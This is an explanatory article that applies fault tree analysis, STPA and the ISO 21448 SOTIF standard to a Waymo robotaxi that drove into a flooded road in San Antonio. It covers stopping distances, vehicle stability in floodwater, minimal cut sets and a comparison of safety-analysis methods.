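# Fault tree analysis of a driverless car entering a flooded or otherwise impassable road

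## The hazard, and how a driverless car is meant to avoid it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it away. What failed, given that the car had detected the water?

In fault tree analysis, the analyst puts one unwanted event, the top event, at the head of a diagram and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Here the top event is a car entering an untraversable lane, a stretch of road that it cannot cross without losing control or suffering damage. Waymo described the detection and the slowing in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The report's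 line for the cause of the defect is blank. Pope and Salazar (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that the car came out of Salado Creek days later.

### From sensor to brake

A driverless car might be travelling at 40 mph (about 18 metres per second) towards a dip that rain has flooded, where the road crosses a creek. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, has to recognise the hazard and apply the brakes. Engineers usually divide this work into four stages.

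The first step is perception, in which software turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as lane edges, a van ahead, or a patch of road whose texture and reflections fit standing water. The software attaches a degree of confidence to this description. For water, the description is always incomplete, because the sensors detect the surface and not the road underneath.

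Prediction estimates how the scene will change over the next few seconds. It mostly concerns other road users, but their movements can also help the ADS assess the flood. If the van brakes hard at the water's edge, or drives through with the water at its hubs, the ADS has evidence about the depth that its own sensors could not supply.

Planning then selects a path and a speed. The car in the example could continue, slow down, stop before the water or turn onto another street. The driving policy is the set of rules that determines this choice, which engineers may write by hand or a model may learn from driving data. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. Some newer systems merge several stages in one neural network. This makes the stages harder to separate in the software, but an investigator can still ask whether the system lacked the information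 it needed or responded wrongly to the information it had.

The faster the car is travelling, the farther away it must recognise the water in order to stop in time. Stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the braking distance, or *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. Assuming a delay of half a second and firm but not emergency braking of 3 m/s², the car needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 26 metres from 25 mph. If it recognises the water 45 metres ahead, it can therefore stop in time from 25 mph, but from 40 mph, braking at the same rate, it enters the water at roughly 23 mph.

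### Operating limits, remote help and the safe stop

A driverless car does not need to recognise a flood at the creek crossing if its operational design domain (ODD) keeps it from setting out for the crossing. The ODD is the set of roads, places, weather and other conditions in which the system has approval to drive. Waymo calls this the "approved scope of operation" in the NHTSA recall report. An ODD can exclude a road permanently or only in certain weather. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes weather-based exclusion at Waymo, which monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather and may pause service during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible.

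Such a limit might close the creek crossing on the example car's map as soon as forecasters issue a flash flood warning. For this to work, somebody must have written the limit beforehand, the warning must reach the operator, and the closure must reach cars already on the road. A flash flood can reach the crossing before the last two steps are complete.

With remote assistance, an ADS that cannot resolve a situation sends images and a request to an operator in a control room, who may confirm that the road is impassable or propose another route. The ADS usually still controls the steering and braking. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 180 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer, so it has to stop, or nearly stop, before the request can help.

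The remaining fallback is a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car stops where it poses the least danger that the circumstances allow. On a 40 mph road, a car stopped in a live lane could be hit from behind, so a shoulder or side street is better where there is one. Wet asphalt also shines, and a fleet that stopped for every reflection would block traffic throughout a rainy day. Designers therefore have to set some level of confidence or apparent depth at which the car stops instead of only slowing. Slowing gives the car time for a better look, but protects it only if it then stops or turns before reaching the water.

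### What makes water untraversable

Moving water can defeat a car by lifting it or by pushing it. Shand, Cox and colleagues (2011), in *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles*, a review for Australia's national flood guidelines, describe the two mechanisms. A car floats when the upward force of the water exceeds its weight, which happens mainly in deep, slow water. It slides when the sideways force of the current exceeds the grip of its tyres, and that grip depends on how much weight still rests on them. In symbols, sliding begins when

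½ρ*C*<sub>D</sub>*AV*² > μ(*W* − *B*)

where ρ is the density of water, *C*<sub>D</sub> the drag coefficient, *A* the area of car facing the current, *V* the speed of the flow, μ the friction between tyre and road, *W* the car's weight and *B* the buoyant lift. Depth raises *B* and *A* together. Flow speed enters as a square, so doubling it quadruples the push.

Smith, Modra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows*, measured both the force needed to move a car sideways in water and the force of the current on it. They put a Toyota Yaris in a tank, filled the tank quickly so that little water could leak into the cabin, and winched the car sideways by its rear axle. Moving the axle took about 4.6 kilonewtons on the dry floor and 2.8 kilonewtons in 0.40 metres of water. At 0.56 metres the rear wheels had lifted and a person could push the car round by hand. They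 measured the force of the current on a 1:18 model in a flume. Scaled up to a full-size car, the force was 2.4 kilonewtons in water 0.36 metres deep flowing at 1.9 m/s, but only 0.9 kilonewtons in water 0.63 metres deep flowing at 0.9 m/s.

Public warnings reduce this to a few depths. The National Weather Service's *Turn Around Don't Drown* campaign page gives 12 inches (30 cm) as the depth of rushing water that carries away most cars, and 2 feet as the depth for SUVs and trucks. In *Turn Around, Don't Drown*, from the Service's Peachtree City office in Georgia, vehicles lose contact with the road at 6 inches and are swept away at 18. A joint warning by the Service and the Texas Department of Public Safety also gives 6 inches as the depth at which tyres start to slide, and 12 as the depth at which many cars float. Devereux (2026), in *Six inches of water can be deadly*, written for the Texas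 transport department, extends the 6-inch warning to heavy pickups in swiftly moving water.

These thresholds for staying away include a safety margin. The Yaris kept practically all of its grip in still water about 6 inches deep. The margin is sensible because a driver at the edge of a flood doesn't know how fast the water is moving or what condition the road under it is in.

Engineers planning for floods use a limit that combines depth and flow. Shand and colleagues proposed the values below for three classes of vehicle, each with a maximum water speed of 3 m/s.

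| Class of vehicle | Length and kerb weight | Deepest still water | Depth × flow speed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small passenger car | under 4.3 m, under 1,250 kg | 0.3 m | 0.3 m²/s |
| Large passenger car | over 4.3 m, over 1,250 kg | 0.4 m | 0.45 m²/s |
| Large four-wheel drive | over 4.5 m, over 2,000 kg | 0.5 m | 0.6 m²/s |

Suppose the dip in the example holds 0.28 metres of still water. The product of depth and speed is zero and the depth is under 0.3 metres, so a small car is within the limit. If the creek is instead running across the road at 2 m/s, the pace of a slow jog, and is only 0.2 metres deep, the product is 0.4 m²/s. That is a third over the small car's limit, although the water is shallower. A large passenger car would still be within its limit of 0.45 m²/s, but only until the flow reached 2.25 m/s. If the car estimated the speed at 2 m/s and the water was actually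 moving more than an eighth faster, the crossing would exceed the limit.

Shand and colleagues called their limits draft and interim, and thought they had extrapolated beyond the range of the available data. In the later tank tests, real cars were somewhat more stable than the limits imply. Smith and colleagues nevertheless kept the limits for small cars and large four-wheel drives almost unchanged, because the tested cars were not the most vulnerable in their classes and a flooded road offers less grip than a laboratory floor. Both reports deal with stationary vehicles and leave out hydroplaning, the loss of contact with the road when a fast car rides up on a film of water. The table therefore does not account for this additional danger to a car arriving at 40 mph.

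Smith and colleagues also discourage drivers from applying the numbers on the spot, because floodwater is murky, its speed is hard to judge even for trained observers, and the current may have washed the road away. An ADS 60 metres away has much the same difficulty. This is a reason for its driving policy to treat water of unknown depth as a hazard even without proof that it is impassable.

### Three classes of failure

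The car on the 40 mph road can end up in the creek through three kinds of failure, and the rest of the analysis depends on distinguishing them.

A detection failure means the car does not perceive the hazard, or perceives it too late to stop. For example, a flooded dip at night might reflect the street lamps much as wet asphalt does, so the perception software labels it as ordinary wet road. The planning stage does not brake for ordinary wet road, so the car drives into the water at 40 mph.

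In a policy failure, the car detects the hazard but its decision rules do not call for the safe response, so better sensors would not help. For example, the software may label the lane as flooded and possibly impassable from 100 metres away, which is ample distance to stop, but follow a rule to slow down and continue.

An ODD-handling failure occurs earlier, when the car operates in conditions that its operator should have excluded, either because no limit covered them or because nobody applied the limit in time. For example, the dispatch system might send the car over a crossing known to flood while a flash flood warning is in force. This may have happened in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on the day of the incident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

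One event can involve more than one of these classes. A car that should have stayed in its depot may also have a faulty rule for floods, and correcting either might have kept it out of the water. The car's outward behaviour does not always identify the class. The car that recognised the water at 45 metres braked steadily but entered it without stopping, and the car with the bad rule also slowed without stopping. The first car would have stopped in time if it had braked twice as hard, so whether to blame its detection or its policy depends on how hard it should be expected to brake. To separate such cases, an investigator needs to know the time and distance at which the label appeared and the command that followed.

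### What a recall report records

Much of the public evidence on such failures comes from recall reports. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a set of federal rules, requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days after it is determined to be safety-related. The first report must name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles or equipment concerned, and describe the defect and the risk. The manufacturer may submit other required details once it has confirmed them, including a chronology of the events behind the decision and the plan for a remedy.

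In law, a recall covers any safety defect in a vehicle or its equipment, even one that can be fixed without a return to the workshop. NHTSA's guidance on automated safety technologies (2016) counts software as equipment, including programs, instructions, code and data, and applies the same authority to self-driving cars. Waymo could therefore recall its software and, as Pope and Salazar reported, insist that the recall did not concern the vehicles themselves.

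The same applies to operating limits, since the maps and weather rules that set where an ADS may drive are also instructions and data. The NHTSA recall report defines the defective product as the ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Those changes were the interim remedy, a temporary measure that a manufacturer reports while it works on the final remedy. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It owned all 3,791 affected vehicles, so it had no other owners to notify or dealers to involve, and it applied the changes to the whole fleet on the day of the event.

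Under NHTSA's guidance, a finding of defect requires no engineering explanation or root cause, so a recall can go ahead without one. The guidance also says that a defect that makes a vehicle lose control may count as safety-related however few injuries are likely. Waymo named loss of vehicle control as the risk. The filing is therefore good evidence of what the car did and what the company changed, but much weaker evidence of why the car did it. An operator can close flood-prone roads to its fleet within hours whether the fault lies in detection, policy or the limits themselves.

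## How fault trees are built and calculated, from 1961

A fault tree lays out the possible causes of an event such as the one in San Antonio, so that an investigator can check them one at a time. Engineers devised the method to study the accidental launch of a nuclear missile, an event too dangerous to let happen even once.

H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis with A. Mearns for the US Air Force around 1961, according to Ericson (1999). They used it to evaluate the Minuteman missile's launch control system. In a later publication on aircraft design, Boeing dated the idea to 1962, the year Bell reported on the study.

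Bell's engineers explained the method with a household hot-water tank, in a chapter reprinted in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*. The tank bursts (*F*) if its relief valve fails (*A*) and the gas keeps burning. The gas keeps burning if the temperature sensor (*B*), the controller (*C*) or the gas valve (*D*) fails. Bell wrote this as *F* = *A*(*B* + *C* + *D*), where multiplication means AND and addition means OR.

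David Haasl of Boeing saw the method's value in 1963, and from 1964 the company applied it to the whole Minuteman system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

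*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the rules for building fault trees. Haasl and three others wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had run a course on the subject since 1975. According to the handbook, drawing fault trees began as an art, and the rules emerged over about 15 years as analysts noticed what successful trees had in common. Carmakers still use the method under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, but Dai (2025) objects in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that events in a classical tree can only happen or not happen.

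### From the drawing to the tree

Suppose a car has two electric brake circuits, one for the front wheels and one for the rear, and either can stop the car alone. Both draw power from a single supply. To keep the tree small, this example leaves out pedal and wiring failures, much as Vesely and colleagues leave out the pipes in their example of a pumping system.

The analyst begins with the top event, which must state what goes wrong and when. For brakes, a usable top event is "neither circuit slows the car when the driver presses the pedal." "Brake failure" is too vague, because brakes that stay off while nobody touches the pedal are working properly. Similarly, a top event for flooding must specify that the water is impassable, because driving into a dip is a fault only in that case. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general can make the analysis unmanageable, while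 one that is too specific can give too narrow a view of the system.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. In this example, the smallest parts are the two circuits and the supply. An engineer designing the front circuit would make its breakdown the top event of another tree, perhaps with a cracked solder joint near the bottom.

Starting with the top event, the analyst then looks for each event's immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. Immediate means only one step back. Sufficient means that the listed causes do produce the event, and necessary means that the event cannot occur in a way the list omits. Vesely and colleagues illustrate the danger of skipping a step with a chain of devices in which D passes a signal to E. If E receives no signal, the immediate cause is that D sent none. An analyst who jumps straight to "D received no signal" misses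 the case in which D received a signal but failed to pass it on.

The brake event occurs only if neither the front circuit nor the rear circuit brakes, so the analyst puts these two immediate causes under an AND gate. If either cause were enough on its own, the analyst would use an OR gate.

Choosing a gate also commits the analyst to a view of what causes what. The inputs of an AND gate jointly cause its output, whereas each input of an OR gate is a more specific version of the output. For example, a valve closed by mistake is one kind of closed valve. Gas that keeps burning helps to cause a burst tank but is not a kind of burst tank, and an analyst who put it directly under an OR gate would have left out the relief valve. When an input to an OR gate turns out to be a cause of the output, an AND gate is usually missing.

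Some causes act only under a certain condition. Fault trees show these with an INHIBIT gate, a special AND gate with the condition written beside it. In one of the handbook's examples, a low temperature blocks a petrol line only if it is below the fuel's freezing point.

Each brake circuit now gets the same treatment. It does not brake if it breaks down or if no power reaches it, so an OR gate goes beneath it. The breakdown is a basic event, because it lies at the chosen level of detail. So is the failure of the supply, which appears under both circuits:

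- Neither circuit slows the car when the driver presses the pedal (AND)
  - The front circuit does not brake (OR)
    - *A*: the front circuit breaks down
    - *S*: the shared supply fails
  - The rear circuit does not brake (OR)
    - *B*: the rear circuit breaks down
    - *S*: the shared supply fails

Analysts list all the inputs to a gate before they develop any of them. Under the "no miracles" rule, they also assume that a part working normally will keep working, even if its failure would stop a fault from spreading. Boeing already had a version of this rule in its Minuteman plan. If a part's normal operation would stop the fault, the analyst has to include that part's failure under an AND gate.

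A diamond marks an undeveloped event, which the analyst lacks the information to break down further. The finished tree covers only those faults that the analyst thought credible and that lead to this top event, so a cause that nobody thought of is missing from every later calculation.

### Parts that work and still cause harm

Vesely and colleagues distinguish failures, in which a part breaks down, from faults, which also include wrong states that arise even though every part did its job. In their example from the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent three messengers to one of his officers with successive versions of his instructions. All three arrived, but out of order, and the battle went worse as a result.

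When an event could be a part failing, the analyst looks for three kinds of fault beneath it in the tree. A primary fault occurs within the part's design limits, as when a tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. A secondary fault occurs outside those limits, as when the same tank bursts above its rated pressure. In a command fault, the part works correctly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, typically because another part sent a wrong signal.

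Their main worked example includes all three. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds, after which a pressure switch should cut power to the pump's motor. If the switch sticks, a timer should cut the power instead. The top event is the tank bursting after pumping has started, and one branch covers the pump running for more than 60 seconds.

This pump works, and it keeps running because the closed contacts of a relay supply power to its motor. The contacts may have welded together, which is a primary fault of the relay. Or the relay may be working correctly, with its contacts held closed because its coil is still receiving current, which is a command fault. The analyst traces that current upstream to an AND gate, which requires both that the pressure switch has stuck and that the timer has not cut the power. Both protective devices act through the relay, so if its contacts weld, neither can stop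 the pump.

In a driverless car, the brakes can correctly carry out an order from the planning stage to brake too little. The analyst records a command fault at the brakes and examines planning next. If the perception software labelled floodwater as wet road, planning may also have worked correctly on a wrong input, so the analyst goes on to examine perception. The classical method could therefore already represent parts that cause harm while working correctly, but it gave less help in estimating how often they do so. The handbook's sample table of failure rates, taken from a reactor safety study called WASH-1400, lists pumps, valves, relays and other hardware.

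### Minimal cut sets

The gates of a finished tree translate directly into the notation that Bell used for the hot-water tank. If *T* is the top event of the brake tree, then

*T* = (*A* + *S*)(*B* + *S*) = *AB* + *AS* + *SB* + *SS*

The letters stand for events and not for numbers, so two rules of Boolean algebra apply that ordinary arithmetic lacks. An event combined with itself is just the same event, so *SS* = *S*. And *S* + *AS* = *S*, because if the loss of the supply is enough to disable the brakes, losing the supply and the front circuit together is not a separate way of disabling them. The same goes for *SB*, which leaves

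*T* = *S* + *AB*

Each term is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. The brakes fail if the supply fails or both circuits fail. Vesely and colleagues work through a water system of the same form, in which the flow stops if one valve fails closed or both pumps fail to run.

This car's brakes are redundant against breakdowns of the circuits, but failure of the supply is a cut set by itself. The car therefore breaks a design rule that no single failure may disable the brakes, which in the tree means that no minimal cut set may consist of one event.

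The earlier tree was small enough that the result was visible in the drawing. The pressure tank already has 3 single events and 10 pairs of events that can burst it, even after Vesely and colleagues combine the secondary faults with the primary ones to shorten the list. Sorting the cut sets by size gives a first ranking. If the basic events are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, a pair has a probability of one in a million and a triple one in a billion.

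### From failure rates to the top event

The analyst then needs a probability for each basic event. The usual model assumes that a part has a constant failure rate λ, so its probability of failing within time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. When this probability is below 0.1, λ*t* is a close enough approximation.

Suppose a workshop checks the brakes after every 100 hours of driving, and the driver does not notice when only one circuit has failed. Each circuit fails on average once in 100,000 hours and the supply once in a million hours. These rates are invented for the example. Over one interval between checks they give

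P(*A*) = P(*B*) = 0.001 and P(*S*) = 0.0001

Real failure rates are rarely known exactly. In the WASH-1400 table, the rate at which an emergency diesel generator fails to start ranges from one in 100 attempts to one in 10. Vesely and colleagues wanted only the order of magnitude, and wrote that extreme precision was neither required nor believed.

The two gates have these formulas:

AND: P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

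OR: P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*)

P(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. If the events are independent, this equals P(*B*), and the analyst can multiply P(*A*) by P(*B*). The OR formula subtracts the probability that both events happen because the sum counts it twice.

When the probabilities are small, the subtraction hardly matters. The rare-event approximation leaves it out and adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. The result is always slightly too high, generally by no more than about 10% as long as the total is below 0.1. For the brakes it gives

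P(*T*) ≈ P(*S*) + P(*A*)P(*B*) = 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000101

or 101 in a million for each interval between checks. The exact figure is lower by one in ten billion.

Working up the original tree gate by gate, without the Boolean reduction, gives a probability more than 80 times too low. Each circuit fails to brake with a probability of about 0.0011, and multiplying the two gives 1.21 in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the two inputs are independent, but here both circuits depend on the same supply. The result would be correct for a car in which each circuit had its own supply of the same quality.

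In the Minuteman plan, Boeing proved that an event shared by branches under an AND gate always makes the result too low. The remedy was to simplify the expression first, as above. Boeing also allowed the shortcut of setting the shared event's probability to one in all but one branch. For the brakes, this gives about 1,100 in a million, which is eleven times too high but errs on the safe side.

### Which event matters most

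With 101 failures expected in a million intervals, an engineer will want to know where an improvement would help most. Vesely and colleagues measure the importance of a basic event by its share of the top-event probability. They add up the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets that contain the event and divide the sum by the top-event probability.

Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the difference that the event makes to the top event:

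*I*(*A*) = P(*T* | *A* happens) − P(*T* | *A* does not happen)

When the basic events are independent, this equals the rate at which P(*T*) changes with P(*A*). For the front circuit, P(*T*) is about 0.0011 if the circuit has broken down and 0.0001 if it has not, so the importance is 0.001. For the supply, P(*T*) is 1 if the supply has failed and 0.000001 if it has not.

| Basic event | Probability | Share of top-event probability | Birnbaum importance |
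|---|---|---|---|
| Front circuit breaks down (*A*) | 0.001 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Rear circuit breaks down (*B*) | 0.001 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Shared supply fails (*S*) | 0.0001 | 99% | almost 1 |

The supply is a tenth as likely to fail as either circuit, but it still accounts for nearly all the risk. Halving its failure probability would reduce the total from 101 to 51 in a million, while halving the front circuit's would reduce it only to 100.5.

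The two measures can differ widely when a part is very reliable. If a better supply failed only once in ten million intervals, its share of the total would fall to about 9%, but its Birnbaum importance would remain almost 1. The share measures how much of the present risk involves the supply, while Birnbaum importance measures how badly the car depends on it, which matters if the estimate of the supply's reliability is wrong.

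### Why a common cause defeats an AND gate

The obvious fix is to give each circuit its own supply. Every cut set is then a pair of events, and the calculated probability falls to 1.21 in a million. This figure depends on the events in each pair being independent, and it can be badly wrong if a single cause not shown in the tree produces both. The same mechanic might have fitted both circuits with the wrong seals, or both controllers might sit in the same compartment and overheat together.

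In the AND formula, P(*B* | *A*) is 0.001 if the circuits are independent, and both break down in one interval out of a million. Suppose instead that whenever the front circuit breaks down, there is a 5% chance that the rear one does too, because the same thing damaged both. The probability of losing both is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million. Each circuit is as reliable as before, but the total for the car with two supplies is about 40 times higher. If *B* always accompanies *A*, P(*B* | *A*) is 1 and the second circuit adds no protection against that failure.

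An analyst who knows of a common cause can add it to the tree as its own basic event, as with the shared supply. It then appears as a separate cut set after Boolean reduction. Common causes that nobody has included in the tree are harder to find. Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling every part with features that could link its failure to those of other parts, such as its manufacturer, location, maintenance and susceptibility to heat, humidity or flooding. A cut set deserves a closer look if all its parts have the same label in some category. A driverless car's tree that treated camera and lidar failures as independent would miss a common cause if heavy rain degraded both.

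The labels only identify candidates. Analysts then use past incidents, further calculation or engineering judgement to decide which candidates need action. Vesely and colleagues call this the most difficult and time-consuming step. If the dependencies are strong and every cut set contains at least two events, they consider the calculated probability useful for comparing designs but not as an absolute figure.

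## Accidents in which nothing broke, and how standards took them in

The basic events in the brake tree are all breakdowns, but an accident can also happen while every part is working. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software kept the thrust reversers locked until the aircraft was on the ground, to prevent pilots from deploying them in flight by mistake. The software detected a landing from the load on the wheels, with a threshold of 6.3 tons, and how fast they were turning. The wheels hydroplaned, and the reversers stayed locked for nine seconds. By then, according to lecture slides by Thomas (2018), the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, and two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

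### The objection to trees of broken parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the spread of software has made accidents in which nothing broke more common, and that fault trees are poorly suited to finding their causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, trace the difficulty to how analysts calculate a system's safety from its parts. Analysts assume that each part behaves the same in the system as it does alone, and that the parts affect each other only in direct and known ways. These assumptions were accurate enough for pumps and relays.

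The calculation also requires failures to occur at random, since otherwise they have no probability. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs and state, it normally does the same thing. If an instruction is wrong for some situation, it is wrong in every copy of the software.

One of their examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

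A list of the ways the sensors, processor and engines could break would not have included this accident. A spare processor running the same program would not have prevented it either. The same may be true of the San Antonio car. If it was programmed to slow down for possible floodwater and continue, its cameras, computer and brakes could all have been working properly.

### Four ways for a stop command to be unsafe

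Leveson's alternative, which she has been developing since 2004, is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and uses feedback from it to maintain a process model, its picture of the process's state. The analyst decides which hazards to prevent, draws the control loops, and then finds the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.

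Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. They apply them to an aircraft's automatic brakes, but the list works equally well for a driverless car's command to stop:

| How the command is unsafe | Example on the 40 mph road |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Untraversable water covers the lane and the ADS does not command a stop |
| The controller gives it, and this creates a hazard | The ADS stops in a live lane because wet asphalt shines, or stops for real water but brakes too gently |
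| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ADS commands the stop 45 metres from the water, when the car needs 62 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The ADS releases the brakes before the car has stopped, or keeps the car at the edge while the water rises |

The San Antonio car slowed down and drove in, which fits at least one example in every row. The table does not identify the cause, but it shows which records would: the time, strength and duration of each braking command.

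Each entry must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's estimate of them. "Water covers the lane" is a correct entry. "The ADS has labelled the lane as dry" belongs to the next step, in which the analyst looks for causes. The controller may have broken down. Its process model may be wrong, which for the flooded road means a detection failure. Its control algorithm may be wrong even though the process model is right, which is a policy failure. It may have received an unsafe command from another controller, such as a dispatch system that sends the car across a creek during a flood warning. Or the brakes may have failed to carry out a correct command.

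The analyst also turns each entry into a requirement. The first row becomes "the ADS must command a stop when untraversable water covers the lane ahead". If the car's specification lacks this requirement, the analyst has found a gap even though nothing has broken.

### Whether a fault tree can hold a missing requirement

The rules of fault trees allow events other than breakdowns, as command faults show. An analyst can write "no requirement to ignore the leg sensors during descent" in a box as easily as "relay contacts weld". Leveson herself published a paper on software fault tree analysis with P. R. Harvey in 1983.

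In the flood tree, the event would be that the driving policy has no rule requiring a stop for water of unknown depth. This event, *G* (for gap), would sit under an AND gate with *C*, the event that the car meets untraversable water. If the rule is missing, it is missing from every car with that software, so P(*G*) is 1 and the probability of both events is P(*C*). Unless something else stops the car, it drives into untraversable water every time it meets it. The arithmetic still works, but P(*G*) has to come from somewhere other than a table of failure rates.

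This answers the objection that a fault tree cannot represent such a cause, but not the objection that it gives the analyst little help in finding one. A fault tree analyst asks what could immediately cause an event, and can only answer from what is already known about the system. STPA adds a fixed set of questions for every command. Its four categories, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete, cover only the ways a command can be unsafe. The analyst still has to supply the circumstances, and someone who had never considered flash floods would fill in the table without mentioning water. Experiments would be needed to show which method prompts people better.

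### An experiment with 21 students

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in much less time. The *STPA Primer* describes STPA's results as a superset of those from the older methods. Both claims come from advocates of the method, and Leveson and Thomas's handbook does not cite the individual studies. Thomas (2012) conceded in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that STPA had no formal structure and that people had applied it ad hoc.

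In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists how each component might fail and works upwards to the consequences. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 of them on master's courses, with some background in embedded software but little experience of safety analysis.

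The students worked in three groups of seven on a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every technique once, on a different system each time, so the experiment produced nine reports. For each technique, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored the lists in two ways. Recall is the number of requirements in a list divided by the total from all three techniques, and coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those concerning a missing input or a wrong output. The averages were:

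| Technique | Recall | Coverage | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |

STPA was more effective than fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021). It also took significantly longer than either, which contradicts the claim that it saves time, at least for beginners. It still had higher recall per minute than fault trees, with nearly twice the recall in about a third more time. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

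The recall figures don't support the claim that STPA found a superset, because they add up to exactly 1. If two techniques had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once, the sum would be higher. So either the techniques never found the same requirement, in which case STPA missed everything the fault trees found, or the total counted shared requirements more than once, in which case recall measures little more than how many requirements each technique listed.

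Coverage is the more informative score, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method, STPA. They acknowledge that students may not represent professionals and that 21 participants is a small sample. With three reports per technique, the experiment is modest evidence that STPA leads beginners to more types of software requirement. The students did not have to explain an accident that had already happened, which is the task in San Antonio. A fault tree has an advantage in that task because it starts from the event.

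### Two standards for two kinds of hazard

Carmakers' standards now treat the two kinds of hazard separately. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which the system departs from its specified behaviour, such as when the motor that turns a lidar seizes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working lidar cannot measure the road beneath a sheet of water.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a missing or wrong requirement for the behaviour of the whole vehicle or for one of its electronic elements. A performance insufficiency means that an element is not capable enough for its task, as when software recognises most flooded roads but not those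 lit by street lamps.

An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until the car meets a triggering condition. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction and possibly leads to a hazardous event. In a fault tree, an AND gate combines the insufficiency with its triggering condition, or an INHIBIT gate takes the insufficiency as its input and the flash flood as its condition.

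The standard's two forms of insufficiency cut across the three classes of failure:

| Class of failure | Performance insufficiency | Specification gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detection failure | The software labels a flooded dip as wet road | Engineers required it to recognise water at 45 metres, when the car needs 62 |
| Policy failure | A learned planner usually stops for water but this time only slows | The rule is to slow down for possible floodwater and continue |
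| ODD-handling failure | The software that closes flooded roads sends the closure too late | No operating limit covers flash floods |

Some cases fit the definition poorly. It refers to electronic elements in the system, so a dispatcher who reads a flood warning and forgets to act on it is hard to classify. For San Antonio, the distinction between the columns matters as much as the one between the rows, because more training data might correct a planner that usually stops for water, but a car that correctly follows a bad rule will keep entering floods until somebody changes the rule.

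The first version of the standard (ISO, 2019) used the term "triggering events" and divided them into those related to algorithms and those related to sensors and actuators. The 2022 edition calls them "triggering conditions" and narrows the first group to planning algorithms, which brings the two groups close to policy failures and detection failures. ISO includes functional restrictions among its measures for reducing risk, such as, in this case, an operating limit that would keep cars away from creek crossings in heavy rain.

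The 2022 edition was still the most recent in mid-2026, so it was current when the San Antonio car entered the water. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on components that use artificial intelligence. It covers how to derive safety requirements for these components and how complete and accurate the data behind them must be.

### Fault trees whose events last for several frames

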